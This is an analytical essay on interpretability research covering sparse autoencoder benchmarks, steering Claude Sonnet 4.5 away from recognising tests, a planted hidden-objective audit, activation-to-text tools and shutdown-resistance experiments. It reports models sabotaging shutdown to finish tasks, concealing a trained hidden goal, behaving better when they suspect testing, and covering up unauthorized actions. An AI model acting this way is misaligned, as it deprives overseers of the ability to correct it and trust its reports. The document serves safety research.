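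The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what the model would do if it believed it was talking to real users. The rise in blackmail showed that the team had found something, but the blackmail rate would have been a bad target for tuning the steering vector. If researchers had kept adjusting the vector until the model misbehaved more, they would no longer have been measuring how often it misbehaves. They could adjust it to suppress the model's awareness of the test, but not to change the misbehaviour rate.

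A project led by Christina Lu started with an even vaguer question, "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two of trying things without a clear goal, the group found that the main direction of variation in the activations seemed to represent this character. The researchers arrived at a testable question only after this finding. They asked whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to manipulate and less sycophantic without reducing its abilities.

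DeepMind's rules might have ended the Assistant project early, since they allow two weeks plus one two-week extension and the project may have needed eight weeks. DeepMind's researchers accept that Lindsey's team has good reasons to work differently. They say its members are often among the first to examine a new leading model, which makes interesting findings likely, and have unusually good judgment about which leads to follow. They doubt that most of their readers have these advantages. Their own account of the Assistant project suggests that starting with proxy tasks might have led nowhere, so the time limit is best understood as protection for researchers who are less sure of their judgment.

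### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly focused on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully. It now concentrates on research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey wants to anticipate how training will shape a model, and gives three other reasons for the change:

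- **Less readable reasoning.** The problem is not limited to Claude Mythos 5.2, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Real incidents.** Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to establish what a model was "thinking" and which circumstances influenced it, and the company has to explain the causes to the public.
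- **Progress on some methods and not others.** A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text is working better. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise, or apply what they learned in training to new situations. But it now describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest components. A study of the Assistant character, for example, can be basic science without explaining any individual neuron.

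Anthropic's decision and DeepMind's do not amount to two independent findings that complete reverse engineering fails. The teams know each other's work well, and Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's post. Also, several of Lindsey's reasons are about urgent needs, which would justify moving people to safety work even if reverse engineering were going well.

Anthropic's horizon is much shorter than DeepMind's, which was about ten years, with special weight on the next two to five. In the invented figures from the earlier comparison, the open-ended programme and the planned project each have about a 15% chance of producing a safety use within ten years, assuming such uses arrive at a steady rate. Within 18 months, the chance is about 3% for the open-ended programme and 6% for the planned project. A team with Anthropic's horizon therefore has a stronger reason to choose planned projects,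 even if it agrees with DeepMind about everything else.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before June 2028, eighteen months after the announcement, so some of the work Lindsey calls medium-term could still arrive late.

### Can researchers trust their proxy tasks?

Researchers who aim at a measurable target tend to find ways to hit it without achieving its purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that only notices when a model writes something like "I should lie now". If 90 of the 100 lies in a test set contain such an admission, the detector catches 90% of the lies, but it would catch only 2% from a more careful model that makes the admission in 2 lies out of 100.

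The team answers that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own tests, compare them with the North Star, and replace a task that no longer tracks it. Where no good proxy exists, they should usually wait. The team's example is detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. This could be extremely important, but nobody knows which of today's experimental versions resemble future models.

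This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify who should do the attacking or what result should make a team abandon its task. Researchers who have spent a year raising a score have little incentive to discover that it is meaningless. A second test would help if other people built it using a different method and nobody optimised for it. If scores keep rising on the main test but level off on the second, the main test has probably stopped measuring progress.

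A commenter under the post noted that making a model begin with "My secret plan is" may work only because current models don't recognize the trick. The commenter suggested building a model organism that does recognize it and testing the method on that. Such an artificial model could be a better guide to future systems than a real one. A DeepMind researcher agreed that a model organism can test a specific expectation about future models, but doubted that exploring one freely would lead to findings that apply to other models. The researcher still preferred a good example in a real model where one exists, as with evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5.

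Every proxy task would lose value if the first dangerous systems were quite unlike today's language models. The team replies that this difference would weaken almost all experimental safety research. It also expects that dangerous systems, if they arrive soon, will be fairly similar to current ones.

### Small wins and breakthroughs

Ngo objected that plans steer researchers away from the largest discoveries. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a similar case in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He writes that the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were already selling spectacles in 1600, a practical invention that let people keep reading as they aged. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to improve the spyglass, and Venice's senators doubled his salary because the instrument could reveal distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and saw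 the moons of Jupiter.

A reader objected that Galileo was not acting out of idle curiosity, because he had long been thinking about whether the Earth goes around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story fits DeepMind's advice quite well, since Galileo was exploring a setting where a discovery was likely to matter.

Bau and DeepMind's team disagree more about goals than about methods. Bau wants to know what thinking is, and AI offers a second example of intelligence that researchers can take apart. DeepMind's team says its framework assumes the main priority is making advanced AI go well. The team considers North Stars less relevant for someone who wants scientific knowledge for its own sake, but still recommends objective tests.

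In its appendix, DeepMind's team responds to the objection about breakthroughs by conceding that basic science may produce the most important insights and that strict time limits may sacrifice some of them. Its members disagree about how much basic science the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it. They defend their advice by arguing that curiosity-driven work attracts too many people because researchers enjoy it. They also describe the two-week limit as a point to decide whether to continue, if researchers still have ideas, or to try another approach to the same problem.

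Whether a strict time limit leads to more breakthroughs depends on how early a great idea starts to look promising. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas that seem equally good, one of which would lead to a breakthrough after long work. If the researcher picks one at random and persists, the chance of choosing the right one is 10%. Trying each idea for two weeks and dropping those that show nothing would take 20 weeks. If the great idea shows promise in its two weeks half the time, and the others never do, this raises the chance to 50%. If the great idea shows promise only one time in 20, the chance falls to 5%. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth in interpretability.

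### The trap between understanding and results

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by Yogesh, argues that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one recording whether researchers learned something real about a model and the other whether a method improved a chosen safety measure. Researchers who work with a model's internals compete with people who use black-box methods, which take less effort. Over time, Yogesh expects, the lines of research that survive will be those that improved the measure, whether or not anybody understood why. Yogesh would rather have researchers commit to one scoreboard.

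Yogesh's example is a tool that translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. It doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, though the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

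Yogesh objects that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and that the describing model may add things the activation doesn't contain. The researchers acknowledge both problems in their paper. Such a tool could report that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't, so Yogesh concludes that the tool fails as an explanation and may fail as a safeguard.

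The evidence that the tool helps in practice is stronger. In a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check the tool's findings. This is a reasonable way to use an unreliable tool, because a false description wastes some of an investigator's time but doesn't determine the conclusion. Yogesh's objection would apply more strongly to an automatic monitor that acts on each description without a second check.

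The DeepMind team partly anticipated the worry about understanding, because a proxy task can itself test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does. The team also expects a project that offers a new method to beat the baselines, and one that offers an insight to lead to predictions that aren't obvious and turn out to be right. The study of reasoning training offers an insight, so Venhoff and colleagues didn't need to show that their way of comparing models was better than every other.

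In principle, then, both measures of success remain. But the team also advises researchers to drop an exploration when they can't find an objective task, and wants to judge reverse engineering by its practical results. A general theory of superposition that has no use yet, and that makes predictions only about features, would do badly by these standards. Whether anyone still works on such a theory will depend on how many researchers and funders reject the team's advice.

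In December 2025, DeepMind's team addressed its advice to the next researcher joining the field. It believed then that most interpretability researchers preferred curiosity-driven basic science, though it admitted it was hard to tell whether too many people were working on reverse engineering. Anthropic has since moved much of its effort to near-term safety work. The next researcher therefore adds less by doing the same, and the case for keeping some people on longer-term research is stronger than it was in December 2025.

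## Do interpretability methods beat simpler ones?

DeepMind prefers simple methods partly because its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was disappointing. SAEs are a good test of whether elaborate interpretability methods are worth the effort, because several groups have compared them with simpler methods on the same tasks.

### What training rewards in an SAE

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model's activations *x* into a long list of numbers *z*, one for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of the activations, *x̂*. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity as small as possible:

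‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², adds up the squared differences between the original activations and the approximation. The sparsity penalty, λ‖*z*‖₁, adds up the sizes of the numbers in *z* and multiplies the total by λ, so using more features increases the penalty. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) also describes a common variant that has no penalty and instead keeps only the largest few numbers in *z*, setting the rest to zero.

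The toy text has activations (2, 5, 3), and every feature is a direction of length 1. An SAE could treat each neuron as a feature, with strengths 2, 5 and 3, for a penalty of 10λ. Or it could split the activations into (2, 0, 1) along the "test" direction and (0, 5, 2) along the "recipe" direction. These parts have lengths of about 2.2 and 5.4, so the penalty is about 7.6λ. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, "test" plus "recipe", which is what researchers hope for.

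However, a single feature pointing along (2, 5, 3) would incur a penalty of only 6.2λ. If recipes that look like tests were common enough for the dictionary to include a feature for them, training would favour merging the two concepts. The formula does not reward an SAE for finding the concepts the model uses, or the ones a safety researcher needs.

### What the standard scores measure

Researchers usually judge SAEs by four measures:

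- how closely they rebuild the activations
- how many features are active at once
- how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activations
- how well a language model can use a feature's written description to tell which texts activate it, known as the automated interpretability score

An SAE can rebuild activations well without finding the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and describes one that used artificial data generated from 128 known features. One type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50, even though the larger allowance makes the data easier to rebuild.

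Averages can also mislead, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). Suppose an SAE has 990 features with clear descriptions, each active on one token in 10,000, and 10 features that nobody can describe, all active on every token. Then 99% of its features have clear descriptions, but about 99% of the features active on a typical token do not. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

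Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing, so its SAE cannot reveal learned computation. Yet in many settings, especially with the larger models, the two kinds of SAE had similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores. The interpretability score fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each word's input with fresh noise.

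Heap and colleagues suspect that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and concepts are rare, and that a random network largely preserves it. An SAE could then find many features that each respond to a single word, which are easy to describe. The researchers also found that the number of different words each feature responded to rose in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones, so SAEs seem to find something learned in real models. The standard scores don't measure this, so researchers need to compare the model with a randomised copy.

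### Detecting a known concept

For a more practical test, Smith and colleagues wanted a task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. Some requests contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks not in the training data. They made the test harder by including harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful question in capital letters.

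They expected SAEs to do best on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. But an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, did clearly better on these prompts than a probe on about 20 SAE features, and slightly better on familiar ones. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the two probes.

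The SAE also discarded information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals had an AUROC 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The larger drop means the probe would rank about one in 20 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 with the original activations.

The comparison slightly favours the linear probe because the researchers had used the SAE to clean the data. With it, they found that some harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. Without the cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned to detect question marks.

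*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already has five standard kinds of classifier. It covered 113 tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper had run a headline on its front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. For each task, the researchers picked the classifier that did best on one set of examples and then scored it on new ones. With SAE probes available, they picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because a weaker method sometimes does best on the first set by luck.

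SAE probes did not help on average when there was very little training data, one class was rare or some examples were mislabelled. They also generalised worse to altered data. One feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature responds mainly to the English words.

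The choice of baseline made a large difference. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the researchers let SAE probes read every token, the share rose to 19.6%, but fell to 8.7% once the baseline could read every token too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues think the choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement between studies, though only matched experiments could show how much.

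Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstruct activations better at a given level of sparsity, but their improvement on the classification tasks was small and not statistically significant.

### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two different tasks, detecting a concept and making a model express it. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts, which came from a published list of SAE feature descriptions.

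Researchers steer with an SAE by increasing one feature's value in *z*. If they also add back the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct, this is the same as adding that feature's direction to the original activations, so an SAE feature is a kind of steering vector. The main rival method also adds a direction, but computes it as the difference between averages, as in the toy example.

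A judge model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. The table gives averages over two Gemma models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
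| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The SAEs did badly even though the concepts came from their own dictionaries. Poor feature labels caused much of the problem in detection, since choosing features with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so the detection test was probably quite easy. Choosing better features for detection did not improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

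Prompting has an advantage in a test like this because developers train models to follow instructions, and "mention baseball" is an instruction. A developer who wants a model to stop recognising tests can't simply ask it to. The steering results are therefore better evidence about controlling a chatbot's topics than about the uses that matter most for safety.

SAEs did better in a retest. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. A feature that was often active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others was labelled the baseball feature. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAE features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though usually still less well than prompting.

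The retest shows that poor labels had hidden some of what SAE features can do, but it was an easier test than the original. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, while *AxBench* fixed its concepts in advance. A safety researcher usually needs a feature for one particular concept, and the retest doesn't show how often an SAE has a good one. The method also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

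Results were less favourable on CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that steering by the difference between averages scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

### Explaining a behaviour without looking inside

Interpretability researchers also try to explain why a model did something. In the shutdown case from the previous section, Google DeepMind's team explained the behaviour without using the model's internals. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, had reported that several models sometimes sabotage a mechanism that would shut them down, which could be evidence that models want to survive.

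Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro works through maths problems in a simulated computer terminal, where it runs a command to get each new problem. After the third, it sees a warning that running the command again will shut the computer down, so it can't both obey the shutdown and finish the task its user set. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately, so even looking around the file system first was a failure.

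The model wrote out its reasoning before acting. When it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task, or at least save its work. The researchers concluded that the instructions conflicted and did not make clear which took priority. If so, the resistance should disappear when the prompt states the priority clearly. To test this, they ran each version of the prompt 1,000 times.

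| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

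Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. If a model had a strong survival instinct, telling it that it would be wiped and replaced should have triggered that instinct. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, but this estimate applies only to these exact prompts.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, and some resistance remained. Google DeepMind's researchers tested Palisade's prompts in their own setup and also found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. Palisade's later paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's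 standing instructions. The DeepMind researchers accept that models may still have a mild preference for self-preservation, but think this setup is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

A commenter objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what safety researchers have long feared, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Clear instructions prevent it in one situation, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. Another commenter replied that the model may only have been reasoning about this particular task and that the case is no longer evidence of a general drive to survive. They largely agree that the model resisted to finish its work but disagree about how worrying that is.

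The researchers didn't have to trust what the model wrote, because they used its reasoning only to form a hypothesis, which they then tested by changing the prompt. White-box methods would have taken substantial resources to apply to a model of this size. The model's written reasoning also revealed a complication that the compliance rates would not have shown. In 33% of the failures without an advance warning, and 89% of the much rarer failures with one, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

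### Finding something nobody was looking for

All the SAE comparisons so far start with a concept the researchers had already chosen. Peng and colleagues argue that this is why SAEs do badly in them. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so they can't contain more information about "harmful intent" than the activations do, and a probe trained directly on the activations has an advantage. SAEs should be more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example to learn what makes people click on a headline. The concept may be familiar, such as surprise, but the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was the one that mattered.

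Peng and colleagues cite a study that some of them helped conduct. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines and other texts, selected the features that predicted an outcome such as the number of clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Another study examined the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots and found that people often preferred toxic answers. Developers could use a finding like that to correct their training data.

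Errors also matter less in this kind of work than in monitoring. If a feature for "surprise" misses a third of surprising headlines, a researcher can still label the headlines directly and check whether surprise predicts clicks, whereas a monitor that misses a third of harmful requests works poorly.

The distinction is convincing, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, which is part of why it fits them. There is also some evidence against it. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find flaws in two datasets and then found the same flaws with ordinary probes. One dataset labelled sentences as grammatical or not, and about 25% of its labels appeared to be wrong. The other was meant to distinguish human writing from AI writing, and its AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

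However, the researchers had already found the flaws with an SAE when they tried the ordinary probes, so they knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues say they might never have noticed their question-mark problem if they had used only linear probes, although they think simpler methods could have found such flaws with more time.

A fairer test would remove hindsight. One group could plant different flaws in ten datasets or models and keep the list secret. Other groups would search for the flaws with equal time and money. Some would use SAEs, and others would read samples, ask a language model to suggest patterns or check which texts most strongly activate a linear probe. A control group would use an SAE trained on a randomised model. The organisers would count each group's false leads as well as the flaws it found. Auditing games, in which teams search a model for a planted goal, already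 come close to this design.

The organisers should also count the flaws that each method finds and the others miss. Suppose that ordinary tools find six of the ten flaws and SAEs find five, including three that the ordinary tools missed. SAEs look slightly worse on their own, but a researcher with both would find nine.

### When a model's internals add something

The linear probes that outperformed SAEs also read a model's activations, so these results are evidence against SAEs for known targets, not against white-box methods in general. In *AxBench*, the best white-box detection method was only slightly more accurate than prompting a language model to judge the text (0.942 against 0.929), but it takes far less compute. A probe on Gemma 2 9B does 3,584 multiplications per token, while a second model of the same size needs roughly nine billion. A developer could run a probe on every conversation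 and send only the ones it flags to the second model. If the probe flags 1%, the second model uses about a hundredth of the compute it would need to read everything. However, the second model would not check the harmful conversations that the probe misses.

A lack of labelled data is now a weaker reason to use an SAE, because language models can write the examples. In *AxBench*, the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, SAEs did not beat the steering vector from the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which needed only one pair of prompts. An SAE is more likely to help when nobody knows what the problem is, and so nobody can write even one such pair.

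Internals also become more valuable when a model's written reasoning is incomplete or misleading. In the shutdown case, researchers could tell from the reasoning which prompt to change. Otherwise, they would have had to guess which prompts to try. Changing prompts also works poorly when the model recognises a test, because realistic tests are very difficult to write, whereas steering can suppress the recognition directly. Researchers could measure how much internals help by repeating the shutdown investigation with two teams, neither of which can read the model's reasoning. One team would have access to the model's activations and the other could only change prompts. The researchers would then compare how often each team found the conflict between the instructions.

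## What interpretability has contributed to the safety of deployed models

Benchmark comparisons don't show whether interpretability has changed what developers do with the models they release. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which built many of the tools, used them on its own models and chose what to publish. Anthropic reports both weak and strong results, but outsiders are more likely to hear about the audits in which the tools found something.

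### An audit with a planted goal

Auditors of a real model don't know what they should find, so they can't easily tell whether their tools work. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise that avoids this problem. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model.

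The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training by imitating human judgment. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the language model on documents that described the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Only the documents connected those five with the rest, so the researchers could be confident that the model was doing whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. They also trained it never to reveal this objective.

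Three of the four teams worked out the cause. The fourth was the only one without access to the training data. That alone is weak evidence that the data mattered, because if one team had failed by chance, it would have been this one a quarter of the time. Better evidence is that the other three made their breakthrough by finding the few documents about reward models in the data. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

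The fastest team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and found one that responded most strongly to the planted documents. Anthropic's researchers were astonished, because the SAE seemed to have extracted something the model was hiding. They then found that semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, worked equally well with the same sentence as the query.

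The SAE did help when the researchers started from a symptom they wanted to explain, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar texts only turned up more recipes. But features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Black-box methods also gave useful clues. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors began its answer with text that looked like private planning notes, it sometimes went on to write that it should not mention reward models. Researchers also had the model write the user's side of a conversation. It had been trained in secrecy only for its role as the assistant, and as the user it eventually asked a question central to its own behaviour.

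No release decision depended on this model, and Anthropic concluded that the work didn't show whether interpretability helps audits in practice. The strongest evidence that it can help comes from a benchmark that repeated this exercise with AI agents in place of the human teams. Agents succeeded without training data by using the natural language autoencoder (NLA) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and read that adding chocolate was an example of known reward-model errors. SAEs did not reliably help. NLAs didn't help when agents could search just the early training documents, because a simple search found the planted ones almost immediately.

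Some details of the method make this success harder to interpret. The researchers built the NLA from a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from the planted documents, so the NLA might have repeated what the copy remembered instead of reading it from the activations. A control experiment could test this by training another copy to talk openly without giving it any activations. A correct answer would help auditors either way, but it would be evidence for interpretability only if it came from the activations. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued. NLAs that read a later layer never mentioned reward models, and auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

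### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took place shortly before Anthropic released the model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), by James Henry, who builds probes for language models, summarises the figures from the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Its written output was enough to cast doubt on the 0% score, but not enough to determine what the score would have been if the model had not suspected a test.

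To estimate that, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from awareness of tests, using directions taken from contrasting prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The model then mentioned tests less often. It took the harmful action between 0% and 5% of the time in most settings, and up to 8% or 9% of the time with some directions.

Chance is a poor explanation for the increase. If the unsteered model's true rate of harmful actions had been 8%, the probability of seeing none in 100 scenarios would have been 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. It is much harder to establish why steering had this effect.

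In the toy model with three neurons, the direction for "this is a test" was (2, 0, 1). Suppose the model also has a feature for caution, with direction (0, 1, 1). A text with activations (2, 5, 3) scores 7 for "test" and 8 for caution. Subtracting the test direction leaves (0, 5, 2), which lowers the test score to 2 and the caution score to 7. If the model then does something reckless, researchers can't tell whether it has stopped recognising the test or has become less cautious. Real networks have far more features, so overlaps like this are likely.

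Anthropic's researchers also steered along random directions. This neither reduced the model's suspicion nor produced harmful actions, so the increase was not simply caused by disturbing the network. But a random direction is unlikely to overlap much with caution, so this control doesn't rule out an overlap between caution and the test direction. Researchers could check by steering along the test direction on openly harmful requests, where it makes little difference whether the model suspects a test. If the steered model complied more often, weakened caution would probably explain part of the 8%.

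Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and it did not conclude that the model was scheming. If Anthropic is right, the steered rate estimates how the model behaves when nothing prompts it to think about ethics, which is still useful for deciding whether to release it.

The corrected figure changed Anthropic's estimate, but even the highest steered rate was no worse than the previous model's 11%, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The effect on its procedures lasted longer. Anthropic used the method again in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where researchers gradually increased the steering on nine alignment tests.

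A black-box alternative is to make tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from a laboratory worker. Signs of test awareness in the activations fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise. Rewriting prompts avoids side effects inside the model, but it removes only the clues the writer notices.

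### Translating activations into text

An NLA's descriptions have to be good enough to rebuild the activations from, and researchers measure this with the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

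To look for unspoken awareness of being tested, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activations at each one. A grading model then checked the descriptions for references to a test, and the researchers counted a response as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions contained one. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

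By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in writing. The researchers also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) of real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. Other accounts of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, give rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in Claude.ai conversations.

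The 5% threshold is a weak test because a result of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A score slightly above 5% may therefore be no higher than the rate in ordinary use. Counting a response when any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test also adds errors. If the grading model wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of responses.

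The measure's response to steering is better evidence. When the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, the measured awareness rose on all six tests they tried, and it fell when they steered the other way. They still warn against reading the percentages literally. On a test in which the model could resort to blackmail, the NLA measured less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens examined from a response of several thousand did not include the relevant passage.

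Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false statements about the text the model is reading "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. The general theme of a description is more reliable than its details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The researchers established this by comparing the descriptions with the text, but nobody can make that comparison for a statement about what the model suspects, so the error rate for the statements that matter most to an auditor is unknown.

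Despite these errors, an NLA helped to trace a fault in Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer in the original language, and they later found such examples. A program that looked for prompts and answers in different languages could have found the same fault without using the model's internals, but somebody would first have had to think of looking for it.

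The researchers also used the NLA to investigate possible dishonesty. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They used another method, which traces how features influence an output, to confirm that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on its own result.

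An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so applying it to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The technique therefore suits audits of selected passages better than constant monitoring. The researchers plan to check for unspoken test awareness in future audits. They acknowledge that asking the model whether a conversation was a test might also work, but the model might not have realized it was a test until asked, or it might lie.

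### Monitors

The main attraction of probes is that they are cheap enough for developers to monitor every conversation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published similar designs for probes ready for use in products. Combining probes with classifiers that read the text reduced both cost and errors.

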